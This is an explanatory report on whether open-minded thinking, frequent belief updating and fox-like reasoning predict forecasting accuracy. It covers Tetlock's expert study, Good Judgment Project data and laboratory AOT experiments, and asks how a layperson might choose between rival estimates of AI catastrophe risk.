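# Do open-minded thinking and belief updating predict forecasting accuracy, and can they show whom to trust on AI catastrophe?

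## What is measured, and why a non-expert would want a marker of good judgment

Forecasting researchers ask people to put probabilities on future events, then score the answers once the outcomes are known. Psychologists have linked accuracy to three habits. One is actively open-minded thinking, a readiness to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view. Another is changing a forecast often and in small steps. The third is what the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls fox-like thinking, which means drawing on many partial ideas and holding them loosely, rather than applying one big idea widely as a "hedgehog" does. These links interest people outside the field because advisers rarely have a scored record, and a visible habit that goes with accuracy might substitute for one.

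A reader who wants to know how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe may hear 1% from one informed person and 20% from another. Each has technical replies to the other's points, but the replies depend on questions about machine learning that she cannot settle. Averaging the two estimates to get about 10% would treat both people as equally good judges, and she doesn't know whether they are.

### The novice and the two experts

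In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks whether a layperson can have good reason to trust one of two rival experts over the other without becoming an expert. He calls this the novice/2-expert problem. Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot check. The novice is also badly placed to judge whether the evidence, if true, would support the conclusion. So novices usually cannot decide whether to believe a conclusion by following the argument for it.

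Goldman proposes that a novice judge how experts perform in debate instead of the content of their arguments. Suppose one expert answers every piece of evidence her rival brings, and the rival never manages to answer hers. The novice can't tell whether the answers are correct, but he can see the pattern, and a natural explanation is that she knows more. This relies on two inferences, that her better performance reflects greater expertise and that greater expertise makes her more likely to be right, and either can fail. Quick and smooth replies are an especially poor sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more.

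Goldman also discusses the weaknesses of other kinds of evidence. Counting the other experts who agree can mislead, because someone who would repeat a colleague's view whether it was true or false adds no support for it. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's formal argument for this rests on an illegitimate assumption, so the value of counting experts is still disputed. Credentials are an indirect form of agreement, because the people who grant them check that trainees have mastered what they themselves consider fundamental. Interests are easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But none of this helps the reader much if the 1% forecaster and the 20% forecaster both have respectable credentials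 and allies, and both have something to gain.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. In his example, an ordinary person in the year 2000 could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something, and a novice can find this out without learning any astronomy.

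This method is poorly suited to AI catastrophe. The question may stay open for decades, and if the answer turns out to be yes, it will come too late to help anyone choose an adviser. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) point out that new analysts need time to build a record, and that some questions, such as those about disruptive technologies, resolve only far in the future. They therefore look for markers of skill that appear before a record does. This is Goldman's indirect route with one improvement. He had to argue that a sign ought to go with expertise, whereas a researcher with enough scored forecasts can count how often it does. But researchers can do this only for questions that have been resolved, and it remains to be shown that a sign that works on those questions also works on one like AI catastrophe.

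### How a forecasting tournament works

Ordinary predictions are hard to score. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%. A forecaster who seems to have been wrong can also claim that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. Tournament organisers deal with the vague wording by requiring a number and with the excuses by setting a deadline.

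Much of the evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five research groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. The winner was the Good Judgment Project (GJP), which began its first year with 2,246 participants. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives a typical question: would Silvio Berlusconi resign, lose re-election or a confidence vote, or otherwise vacate office before 1 January 2012? Organisers can score a forecast only if the question sets a deadline and defines what would count as a yes, as this one does.

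In the first two years, questions stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 102. Participants chose which questions to answer and could change a forecast at any time until the question closed. They were paid a flat $150 or $250 a season. Accuracy could earn them a place on a public leaderboard but no extra money.

At the end of each season, GJP named the most accurate 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams with one another for the next season. The name is based only on accuracy, so it doesn't by itself show how a person thinks. A superforecaster's later accuracy is also partly due to working in a team. When Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned ordinary participants to work in teams or alone, the teams forecast better.

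AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, written with AI forecasting in mind, lists as a major limitation that the project's questions were mostly about geopolitical events no more than a few years ahead.

### Brier scores, calibration and discrimination

The standard measure of error is the Brier score. If f is the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, the score on a yes/no question is

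2(1 − f)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way. Someone who says 70% scores 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 if the event happens and 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 if it does not. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not.

Forecasters also do best under this scoring rule by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. Exaggerating to 90% or retreating to 50% would give her a worse expected score of 0.50. In general, someone who believes p and states q has an expected score of 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p.

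A single score is weak evidence of skill. In September 2011 GJP asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, roughly how often such events happen, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on that question, worse than untrained people working alone, who averaged 1.31. It is hard to say what the teams should have done differently, and only an average over many questions separates skill from this kind of luck.

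The average mixes two abilities. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Discrimination (Mellers and colleagues call it resolution) is giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. Imagine 100 questions, of which half resolve yes, and three forecasters:

- Ann says 50% every time. Half the events do happen, so her calibration is perfect, but she has told nobody anything. She scores 0.50.
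- Ben gives 80% to fifty of the questions and 20% to the rest. Forty events in the first pile happen, and ten in the second. He is as well calibrated as Ann, and he discriminates. He scores 0.32.
- Carla makes the same two piles as Ben but says 100% and 0%. She discriminates exactly as well as he does and is badly overconfident. She scores 0.40.

The average Brier score equals calibration error, minus discrimination, plus a term for the variability of the outcomes. For Carla that is 0.08 − 0.18 + 0.50 = 0.40. Separating calibration from discrimination matters for thinking styles, because a habit that only made people more modest could make someone like Carla forecast as well as Ben, but it could not do that for someone like Ann. Mellers and colleagues found that the superforecasters' accuracy came in large part from better discrimination.

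Raw averages are still unfair when people pick their own questions, since those who pick easy ones will get better scores. Working with the GJP data, Atanasov and colleagues carried each forecast forward until the forecaster changed it, scored it every day, and averaged the daily scores. They then compared the result with other people's scores on the same question, in units of the standard deviation (the typical spread around the mean). Lower Brier scores are better, so if the average on a question is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.20, a forecaster who scores 0.30 is one standard deviation better than average. The mean of these comparisons across questions is the forecaster's standardized accuracy. Most of the original papers report a useful marker as a negative correlation with error. This report reverses the signs from here on, so that a positive correlation always means better accuracy.

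### Three habits, measured in different ways

Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) is a reasoning style described by the psychologist Jonathan Baron. According to Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, it includes weighing new evidence against a favoured belief, spending enough time on a problem before giving up, and considering other people's opinions carefully. Their short questionnaire drew on a much longer one that Keith Stanovich and Richard West developed with college students. Two items from the longer scale appear in *The Ideological Turing Test*, a 2025 paper on open-mindedness. One is that people should consider facts that go against their own views. The other is "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", and disagreeing with it raises the score.

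Many people would endorse the first item and then fail to act on it. Stanovich and Toplak (2023) acknowledge in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* that researchers mostly measure AOT by questionnaire and seldom by performance. Strictly speaking, an AOT score records which standards of thinking a person approves of. People who approve of those standards may well be more likely to use them, but this needs evidence.

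In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock quotes the Greek poet Archilochus's line that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. He used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's version of the pair to classify experts. His foxes draw on varied traditions and improvise when events change, while his hedgehogs work devotedly within one tradition. Researchers usually use a self-report scale to place people between fox and hedgehog, as they do to measure AOT, but the two scales differ in content. For example, an open-minded hedgehog might search hard for evidence against her one big theory, find none that persuades her, and keep the theory.

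The forecasting platform records belief updating, so no questionnaire is needed to measure it. Atanasov and colleagues illustrate their measures with an imaginary forecaster predicting whether Bashar al-Assad would cease to be president of Syria by a certain date. She starts at 25%, later re-enters 25%, moves to 45%, and then drops to 9%. Her update frequency is 3, because the first 25%, the 45% and the 9% count as forecasts, while the re-entered 25% counts only as a confirmation. Her update magnitude is 28 points, the average of a 20-point and a 36-point change.

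The frequency and magnitude of updates can vary separately. A forecaster may revise constantly by a percentage point or two, or once by fifty. A small magnitude is also ambiguous, because it could come from stubbornness or from a first forecast so good that it needed little correction. Magnitude is undefined for anyone who never changes a forecast.

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, classify belief updating as behaviour, and actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and the fox–hedgehog scale as disposition. Atanasov and colleagues found that frequent updaters scored higher on open-mindedness, so the habits overlap. But evidence that one of them is associated with accuracy is not automatically evidence for the others, and it would be a mistake to combine the three sets of studies as if they all measured the same trait.

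### What a correlation is worth to someone choosing

Studies of these habits mostly report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together. An r of 0.20 means little to a person with two advisers in front of her. A more useful number is the correct-pick rate: draw two forecasters at random, back the one who scores higher on the marker, and ask how often that person is also the more accurate. If both measures follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the rate is

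1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, credits this conversion to a 1994 paper by Dunlap. With r at 0 it gives a coin toss, and with r at 1 the pick is always right.

| Correlation with accuracy | Correct-pick rate |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 53% |
| 0.20 | 56% |
| 0.45 | 65% |
| 0.75 | 77% |

For small correlations, each extra 0.10 adds about three percentage points to the chance that someone above average on one measure is also above average on the other. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) give a familiar example in *Common language effect size for correlations*. The heights of fathers and sons correlate at 0.40, so a man of above-average height has a 63% chance of having a son of above-average height. That connection is real, but it is too weak to predict a single case with much confidence.

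The rate describes random pairs from the group in which the researchers measured r. The odds of picking the more accurate forecaster are better than the table shows when two people differ greatly on the marker, and barely better than even when they score nearly the same. A rate based on tournament volunteers may not apply to two prominent specialists, who have already been through considerable selection. The forecaster who is more accurate overall can also be less accurate on the question that prompted the choice. For example, the trained teams were generally more accurate than the untrained people who worked alone, but they did worse on the question about a lethal confrontation at sea.

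## Tetlock's long-run study of experts: foxes and hedgehogs

The idea that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs comes from a study of political experts that Tetlock began in the 1980s and finished in 2003. He describes it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005, reissued in 2017). The study's participants gave opinions on politics for a living, so they are more like the advisers a non-expert has to choose between than the GJP's volunteer forecasters are.

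### The experts and their questions

*Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) reports that Tetlock recruited 284 people whose professions included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. The opening chapter of Tetlock's book, reprinted in Barnes & Noble's *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, describes them as professionals from academia, government and think tanks. He asked them about countries and topics inside and outside their specialties. He also asked how they had arrived at their forecasts and what they thought of the ones that failed.

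Tetlock asked experts, for example, whether apartheid would end without violence, whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev, and whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*). These questions looked up to five years ahead from 1988. Tetlock often sorted outcomes into three states, such as better, the same or worse, and each expert divided 100% probability among them.

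Tschoegl and Armstrong give the total as 82,361 forecasts, while the Long Now Foundation (2007), summarising a talk by Tetlock, gives 28,000. The figures are compatible if the larger one counts every probability separately. A question with three possible outcomes takes three probabilities, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,500.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the test was hard on experts, according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* on the Jason Collins blog. Tetlock wanted questions that experts would not dismiss as stupid, so he left out many on which they would easily have beaten the public. Caplan has a point about how much experts know in general, but his objection matters less for the comparison between foxes and hedgehogs, because Tetlock chose questions the same way for both.

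### Experts against simple rules

The experts were badly overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events they considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. According to a review of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of those they considered sure things did not. Tschoegl and Armstrong report that the experts barely outperformed well-informed non-experts, if at all, and often did worse than someone who gave each of the three possible outcomes an equal chance.

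Tetlock also compared the experts with mechanical rules. The simplest rule set each probability to the outcome's base rate, which is how often it had occurred in the past. Others assumed that a country's latest trend would continue. The most elaborate were autoregressive distributed lag models, which estimate how a quantity depends on its own past values and those of related quantities. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post about Tetlock's book, lists the results on a combined measure, where higher is better.

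| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's trend | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of each case's trend | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Base rates from the whole period, including the years to be forecast | 0.00 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past, restrictive version | −0.025 |
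| Base rates from the recent past, expansive version | −0.045 |

Foxes beat random guessing and all the base-rate rules, but not the rules that extrapolated trends. Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing. Tschoegl and Armstrong's statement that neither group beat simple rules is therefore true only of the trend rules. LeCompte writes in a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* that hedgehogs predicted too much change, which hurt their accuracy because predicting that the current trend will continue works so well.

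The best human forecasters could account for about 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs for less than 7%. The lag models averaged 47%. So in forecasting a country's government spending, for example, switching from a fox to a model would have improved accuracy more than switching from a hedgehog to a fox. But these models must be fitted to a long series of past values, which doesn't exist for an event that has never happened.

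### How Tetlock measured thinking style

Tetlock looked for what distinguished the better forecasters from the worse ones. Thinking style had the strongest link with accuracy. Education, years of experience, access to classified information and whether they were on the left or the right made no significant difference.

He measured it with a questionnaire of 13 statements, which Overcoming Bias' *Quiz* reproduces. Each statement's weight came from factor analysis, a technique that identifies answers that tend to go together and measures how closely each one follows the shared pattern. The blog rescaled the weights into points, so a complete hedgehog scores −54 and a complete fox scores 54.

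Whether respondents place themselves nearer Berlin's fox or his hedgehog carries the most weight, at 7 points. Disliking questions that "can be answered in many different ways" subtracts 6. Three statements, worth 12 points together, concern the world more than the person, such as whether politics is "more cloudlike than clocklike" (inherently unpredictable). Another three, worth 14 points together, concern openness to other people's views. One of these, about being eager to consider a different opinion after making up one's mind, would fit on an AOT questionnaire.

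A fox on this scale is therefore someone who is comfortable with ambiguity, listens to opponents and doubts that politics is predictable. That doubt is a belief about the subject matter, and it was largely correct in Tetlock's domain. It gave experts a good reason to avoid extreme probabilities, whatever their habits of thought. The same belief would help less in a field where a simple theory works well.

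### What foxes did better

Foxes did better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination, according to *Expert Political judgment* on the Jason Collins blog. Atanasov and Himmelstein report the book's correlation between foxiness and calibration as 0.35 in a table and 0.30 in their text, and list none for discrimination. The discrepancy matters little for choosing an adviser, because the foxier of two experts would be the better calibrated 61% of the time with the first figure and 60% with the second.

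The advantage in discrimination is important all the same, because foxes could not have gained it just by being more cautious.

Foxes also responded more to evidence than hedgehogs did. Tetlock asked experts in advance how likely various outcomes would be if their own view of a situation were right, and how likely if a rival view were. Given those answers, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, determines how much each expert should change their mind once the outcome is known. According to Collins, foxes moved 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs 19%, so both groups changed their minds too little.

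The most surprising result is that hedgehogs forecast worse inside their own field than outside it, whereas foxes forecast better. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock said that hedgehogs do worse on long-term forecasts, and worse still when they know more. This may be because a committed theorist can use extra knowledge to defend the theory, and has more room to apply it when forecasting the distant future. The finding about experts' own fields compares subgroups within a sample of 284, so it is less certain than the overall gap between foxes and hedgehogs. But it is the part of the book most relevant to AI catastrophe, where many of the people giving probabilities are specialists looking years ahead in their own field. When two of them otherwise seem equally credible, it might not be safe to trust the one who knows more.

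Political extremism mattered in a similarly lopsided way. Extreme hedgehogs did far worse than moderate ones, while among foxes it made little difference.

More foxiness may not always be better. In one exercise, Tetlock tried to open experts' minds by having them consider alternative scenarios before they forecast. The hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that did not suit them and scored as before. The foxes took them seriously and got worse, because they gave too much probability to unlikely scenarios. Tetlock could also lead more foxes than hedgehogs to give probabilities that added up to more than 100%. In *Book review* (2006), Bayesian Investor asked whether the link between foxiness and accuracy persists at the far fox end of the scale or whether the most fox-like people lose some accuracy. A correlation cannot answer this because it measures only how well a straight line fits the data.

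Tetlock tested several defences of hedgehogs in the book, as he and Dan Gardner point out in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011). Tschoegl and Armstrong make a more practical case for hedgehogs. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was close to the average of the foxes', so the hedgehogs' errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Tschoegl, who used to forecast the Japanese economy for a bank, suggests consulting four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic one, then using the average as the forecast and the spread as a measure of risk. This works for a client who can consult six people, but it doesn't help someone with two advisers work out which is nearer the truth.

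### Fame and balanced commentary

Non-experts can rarely give an adviser a questionnaire, but they can see how famous the adviser is and read what the adviser writes, and Tetlock measured both.

More famous experts were more overconfident. Tetlock measured fame by combining how often experts advised policy makers, consulted for government or business, and gave interviews to the media. This measure correlated at −0.33 with freedom from overconfidence, and a count of media mentions correlated at −0.26. Of two experts, the less famous would be the less overconfident about 61% of the time.

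Tetlock thought the causation ran both ways. Overconfident experts are more quotable, and they may also seek more attention. In the opening chapter, he says that his indicators of good judgment are inversely related to the qualities the media prize in pundits, especially the tenacity to win ideological fights. Goldman warned that a smooth performance in debate is an unreliable sign of expertise. Tetlock's result suggests that for people who see experts mainly on television, it could even be evidence against expertise, because producers have already selected for it.

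Experts who balanced "on the one hand" with "on the other" in their commentary were less overconfident, with a correlation of 0.37, and also less prominent. Tetlock also scored the experts' explanations for integrative complexity, which is how far a text recognises different perspectives and connects them. This score correlated at 0.31 with calibration. Other researchers have since used computers to score forecasters' rationales for the same quality.

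These correlations are about as large as the one for the fox–hedgehog questionnaire, and an outsider can get the evidence behind them more easily. But they concern overconfidence and calibration, and someone like Ann, who always says 50%, can do well on both without knowing much.

### A weaker result in the Good Judgment Project

GJP let researchers check the fox result on many more people. Mellers, Stone and colleagues analysed 743 participants who forecast in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. The correlation between foxiness and standardized accuracy was 0.09, which gives a correct-pick rate of 53%. They wrote that only one of their three measures of open-mindedness, AOT, was significantly correlated with accuracy, at 0.10.

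It is hard to see how a correlation of 0.10 could be significant and one of 0.09 not. With 743 people, 0.09 easily passes the usual 5% test, and would fail only if fewer than about 475 of them had answered the question. It is fairer to conclude either that both links were real but tiny or that neither was secure. Foxiness and AOT were also almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.09, so people who called themselves foxes were only slightly more likely than others to endorse open-minded standards.

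The paper is unclear about what it measured. The text describes a single question that quotes Berlin's distinction and asks people to place themselves on a scale from 1 to 5. But the summary statistics show scores from 1.9 to 6, which one five-point question cannot produce. Such scores would fit an average over several items.

Atanasov and Himmelstein returned to the GJP data with two more years of forecasts and a ten-item fox–hedgehog scale. Among the 311 people who had completed the scale, the correlation between their scores and accuracy was 0.08, which was not significant. The result is consistent with a correlation anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.19. The researchers concluded that the finding from Tetlock's book "did not replicate" in the tournament. They also corrected David Epstein's claim in *Range* (2019) that GJP identified a group of "the foxiest forecasters". The project never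 used foxiness to choose superforecasters or to weight anyone's forecasts. Epstein told them he planned to edit the sentence.

### Why the two results might differ

Foxes were slightly more accurate than hedgehogs in both GJP analyses, which is the same direction Tetlock found. But we still need to explain why the correlation dropped from 0.30 or 0.35 to less than 0.10.

The questionnaire's low reliability partly explains the weaker correlation. Its ten items had a reliability of 0.31, on a scale from 0 (answers to different items have nothing in common) to 1 (they agree perfectly). Psychologists usually want at least 0.70. Random noise in a questionnaire weakens its correlations with other measures by a factor equal to the square root of its reliability. Dividing the observed 0.08 by the square root of 0.31 gives an estimate of about 0.14 for a perfectly reliable questionnaire, which is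 still less than half of Tetlock's figure.

Another difference is that Tetlock's correlation is with calibration, while the GJP correlations are with overall accuracy, which depends more on discrimination. In the GJP data, calibration correlated at 0.51 with accuracy on the same questions. If foxes were more accurate only because they were better calibrated, a correlation of 0.30 with calibration would become a correlation of about 0.15 with accuracy (0.30 × 0.51). Measuring with the noisy scale would reduce it further to just under 0.09, almost exactly what GJP found.

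That match is slightly closer than it should be, because both steps exaggerate the shrinkage. Tetlock's foxes were also better at discrimination, so their correlation with accuracy should have been above 0.15. His own scale can't have been perfectly reliable either, so noise had already weakened his correlation of 0.30. Still, the calculation shows that we should expect a correlation roughly as low as the GJP's even if Tetlock was right about his experts. Atanasov and Himmelstein are right that the fox–hedgehog scale has failed as a guide to picking forecasters in an open tournament, but the GJP result is weak evidence against the original finding.

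Another cause they suggest is that people learn which answer looks good once a measure becomes famous. Tetlock's book had been out for six years when the tournament began, and GJP recruited partly through science blogs, whose readers might well have heard of the book. The answers give this explanation only mixed support. The average was 3.82, which Mellers, Stone and colleagues read as leaning slightly towards the hedgehog, an odd result if people were trying to look good. But if the scores actually came from a seven-point scale, the average leaned slightly towards the fox.

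Tetlock's participants also differed from GJP's. His hedgehogs had often spent a career on one theory and tied their reputation to it. A volunteer who ticks "more of a hedgehog" may have no theory of world politics and just like tidy explanations. GJP's volunteers had chosen to enter a contest that would publish their errors, which probably put off the most dogmatic people, and a correlation shrinks when a sample leaves out one end of the range. Atanasov and Himmelstein accept that the measure may still help identify the more accurate subject-matter experts. If so, Tetlock's figure is a better guide than GJP's for choosing between two prominent specialists, although it rests on one study of one field.

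Finally, Tetlock found hedgehogs weakest on long-range forecasts, but GJP's questions typically closed within a few months. GJP also recalculated forecasters' Brier scores whenever a question closed, so a hedgehog who had been overconfident in October could see that this had hurt her score and be more careful by November. Someone forecasting five years ahead gets no such feedback until the five years are up.

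## Questionnaires and laboratory tasks on actively open-minded thinking

GJP's fox–hedgehog scale was so unreliable that its weak link with accuracy is hard to interpret. The questionnaire for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) is a better measure, but its link with accuracy in tournaments is still small. Psychologists have also run experiments on why people who score well on it might judge uncertain things more accurately.

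### Where the questionnaire came from

Baron saw AOT partly as something to teach. According to Haran and colleagues, Baron and two colleagues ran an eight-month course in the 1980s to make students less prone to bias. In his later writing, he advocated teaching AOT itself.

Stanovich and West studied the connection between AOT and belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. GJP's entry tests included a problem that tests for this bias, which Mellers and colleagues quote: if all flowers have petals and roses have petals, does it follow that roses are flowers? It doesn't, even though roses are flowers, and someone who answers yes has relied on what she knows about roses instead of the argument. Stanovich, West and others found that people with high AOT scores were less susceptible to this mistake.

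For the short scale, Haran and colleagues used the items that Baron thought most relevant to people who aren't students, and edited some of them. Respondents rate seven statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Agreement with three of them raises the score:

- It shows good character to let an opposing argument convince you.
- People should take account of evidence against their beliefs.
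- They should revise those beliefs when new evidence comes in.

Agreeing with the other four statements lowers the score. They are that changing one's mind is a sign of weakness, that intuition is the best guide to decisions, that it is important to stand by one's beliefs against the evidence, and that one should disregard evidence that conflicts with them. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used an eight-item version with a five-point scale.

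None of the seven statements mentions looking for more information, which makes the main result of the experiments rather surprising.

### Three experiments on gathering information

Haran and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. In the first study, 183 people each did four counting tasks. In each task, a jumble of objects, such as 42 mathematical symbols of four types, appeared on the screen for four seconds. Participants then said which type was the most common and gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the total number of objects. They could look again as often as they liked before answering, but they earned 50 cents however well they did.

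Participants looked between five and six times on average. Those who looked more often were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.42 for picking the right type and 0.31 for giving ranges that contained the true total. Judging from the paper's regressions, AOT correlated at 0.25 with the number of looks, 0.18 with picking the right type and 0.28 with giving such ranges. None of the rival traits predicted accuracy, including grit, enjoyment of hard thinking, and a habit of holding out for the best option. Neither did the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers, although people who did well on it also tended to score high on AOT.

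Haran and colleagues concluded that open-minded people did better because they looked more. After adjusting for the number of looks, the researchers found that AOT was no longer linked to picking the right type and was less strongly linked to good ranges.

An adjustment of this kind can't establish causation, so in the second study Haran and colleagues no longer let participants choose how much to see. They randomly assigned 220 new participants to see each display two, five or eight times. If open-minded people also made better use of what they saw, they should still have done better, but neither open-mindedness nor any other trait measured predicted performance on either task.

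The evidence for their explanation is mixed. Extra looks helped people pick the right type up to a point, with 61% of choices correct after two looks, 72% after five and 71% after eight. But they didn't improve the ranges, which contained the true total 41% of the time after two looks, 41% after five and 37% after eight. That makes it hard to see how extra looks could explain why open-minded people gave better ranges in the first study, which was the stronger of AOT's two links with accuracy. Perhaps looks help more when people choose to take them. Or perhaps more diligent participants both read the questionnaire carefully and worked harder on the task. The null result for picking the right type isn't conclusive either, since a study of 220 people would miss a correlation of 0.18 about a quarter of the time.

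AOT is supposed to matter most when evidence threatens a belief that someone already holds. Haran and colleagues acknowledge that their counting tasks could not test this, because participants were not already attached to any belief about how many symbols were on a screen.

### When the evidence points the wrong way

The third study was closer to real forecasting. Two hundred people predicted the winners of ten American football games, with small prizes for accuracy. The games came from one week of the 2003 season, but nobody knew or guessed this. Before each prediction, participants could request up to ten facts, one at a time, such as the teams' records, recent results and injuries. On average, they asked for about two facts per game and got 5.65 of the ten games right. Always picking the team with the better record would have got six right. Their average confidence was 71%, which was 14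 points too high.

The team with the better record won six of the ten games. In those six, people who had requested more facts were more accurate (a correlation of 0.31), as were people with higher AOT scores (0.21), who were also less overconfident. The other four games were upsets, and in those, people who had requested more facts were less accurate (−0.50). The correlation between AOT and accuracy was also negative (−0.13), though just short of significance. Open-minded participants gathered more evidence and followed it more closely, so they were wrong more often when it was misleading.

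Haran and colleagues analysed upsets separately from the other games, but a forecaster doesn't know beforehand which games will be upsets. If scores varied about equally in both kinds of game, their figures imply a correlation between AOT and accuracy of between 0.05 and 0.10 across all ten games. Four upsets in ten games is about the league's historical average, so the week was typical in that respect. This suggests that when the available evidence is only moderately predictive, gathering more of it may not improve accuracy much.

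### Results from forecasting tournaments

Tournament researchers gave participants the questionnaire before they forecast, then compared the scores with accuracy on real events. Mellers and colleagues analyzed 199 forecasting questions from GJP's first two seasons. Atanasov and Himmelstein analyzed four seasons of data on GJP forecasters who worked alone. Himmelstein and colleagues used data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later IARPA-sponsored tournament on combining human and machine forecasts. Its forecasters were volunteers in 2018 and paid Mechanical Turk workers in 2019.

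| Sample | People | Reliability of AOT scale | AOT and accuracy | Intelligence tests and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GJP, first two seasons | 743 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| GJP, four seasons, working alone | 379 (409 for intelligence) | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Hybrid competition, volunteers | 326 | 0.64 | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.22 |
| Hybrid competition, paid workers | 547 | 0.24 | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.23 to 0.30 |

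The ranges arise because Himmelstein and colleagues scored accuracy in three ways and reported two intelligence tests separately for the paid workers. The two GJP samples overlap, so their matching results of 0.10 are not independent evidence.

Intelligence correlated with accuracy at 0.27 among GJP forecasters, so picking the more intelligent of two would identify the more accurate one 59% of the time, compared with 53% for picking the more open-minded one. Intelligence tests also predicted accuracy in every sample, whereas AOT predicted it nearly as well only among the volunteers. But the tests' advantage may shrink with practice. Mellers and colleagues found that scores on a test of visual pattern-matching correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions of the tournament and at only 0.10 on the last 50.

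AOT added little when Mellers and colleagues used it to predict accuracy alongside intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork. Intelligence and knowledge contributed significantly, but AOT did not. In a fuller statistical model, AOT had a small effect of 0.07 (plausible range 0.01 to 0.13). The researchers described it as a less consistent predictor than the others.

Atanasov and Himmelstein fitted models that keep a predictor only if it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The candidates included how often forecasters changed their forecasts and how close those forecasts were to the crowd's. All four models dropped AOT, but two also dropped intelligence and the other two gave it almost no weight, so the result doesn't show a weakness particular to AOT. Tests taken beforehand add little to predictions of accuracy once researchers can observe how people forecast.

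The tournament data also fit poorly with the laboratory explanation that open-minded people forecast better because they gather more information. If that were the reason, they should put more work into each question. But Mellers and colleagues found that AOT correlated at just 0.05 with the number of forecasts people made per question and at 0.05 with the time they spent on a question before forecasting. Neither is a direct measure of research, and both would miss time spent reading newspapers elsewhere. Still, these figures show no sign of the persistence that Haran and colleagues observed. Mellers and colleagues suggest instead that AOT improves forecasts because it goes with better norms of thinking, which is plausible but doesn't explain much about how the improvement happens.

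### Why the scale failed among paid workers

A reliability of 0.24 on eight items implies an average correlation of about 0.04 between any two answers, so paid workers who endorsed one open-minded statement were barely more likely than the others to endorse another. Adding up their answers therefore did not produce a meaningful score. Some may have rushed, or the workers may have understood the statements differently from the volunteers.

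Himmelstein and colleagues name poor reliability as a possible cause of the missing correlation. If AOT mattered as much to the paid workers' accuracy as it did to the volunteers', the drop in reliability from 0.64 to 0.24 would multiply the observed correlation by √(0.24/0.64), or 0.61, reducing it from the volunteers' 0.15–0.20 to 0.09–0.12. The paid workers' actual correlations were lower still, at 0.00–0.04, though chance could account for the remaining difference.

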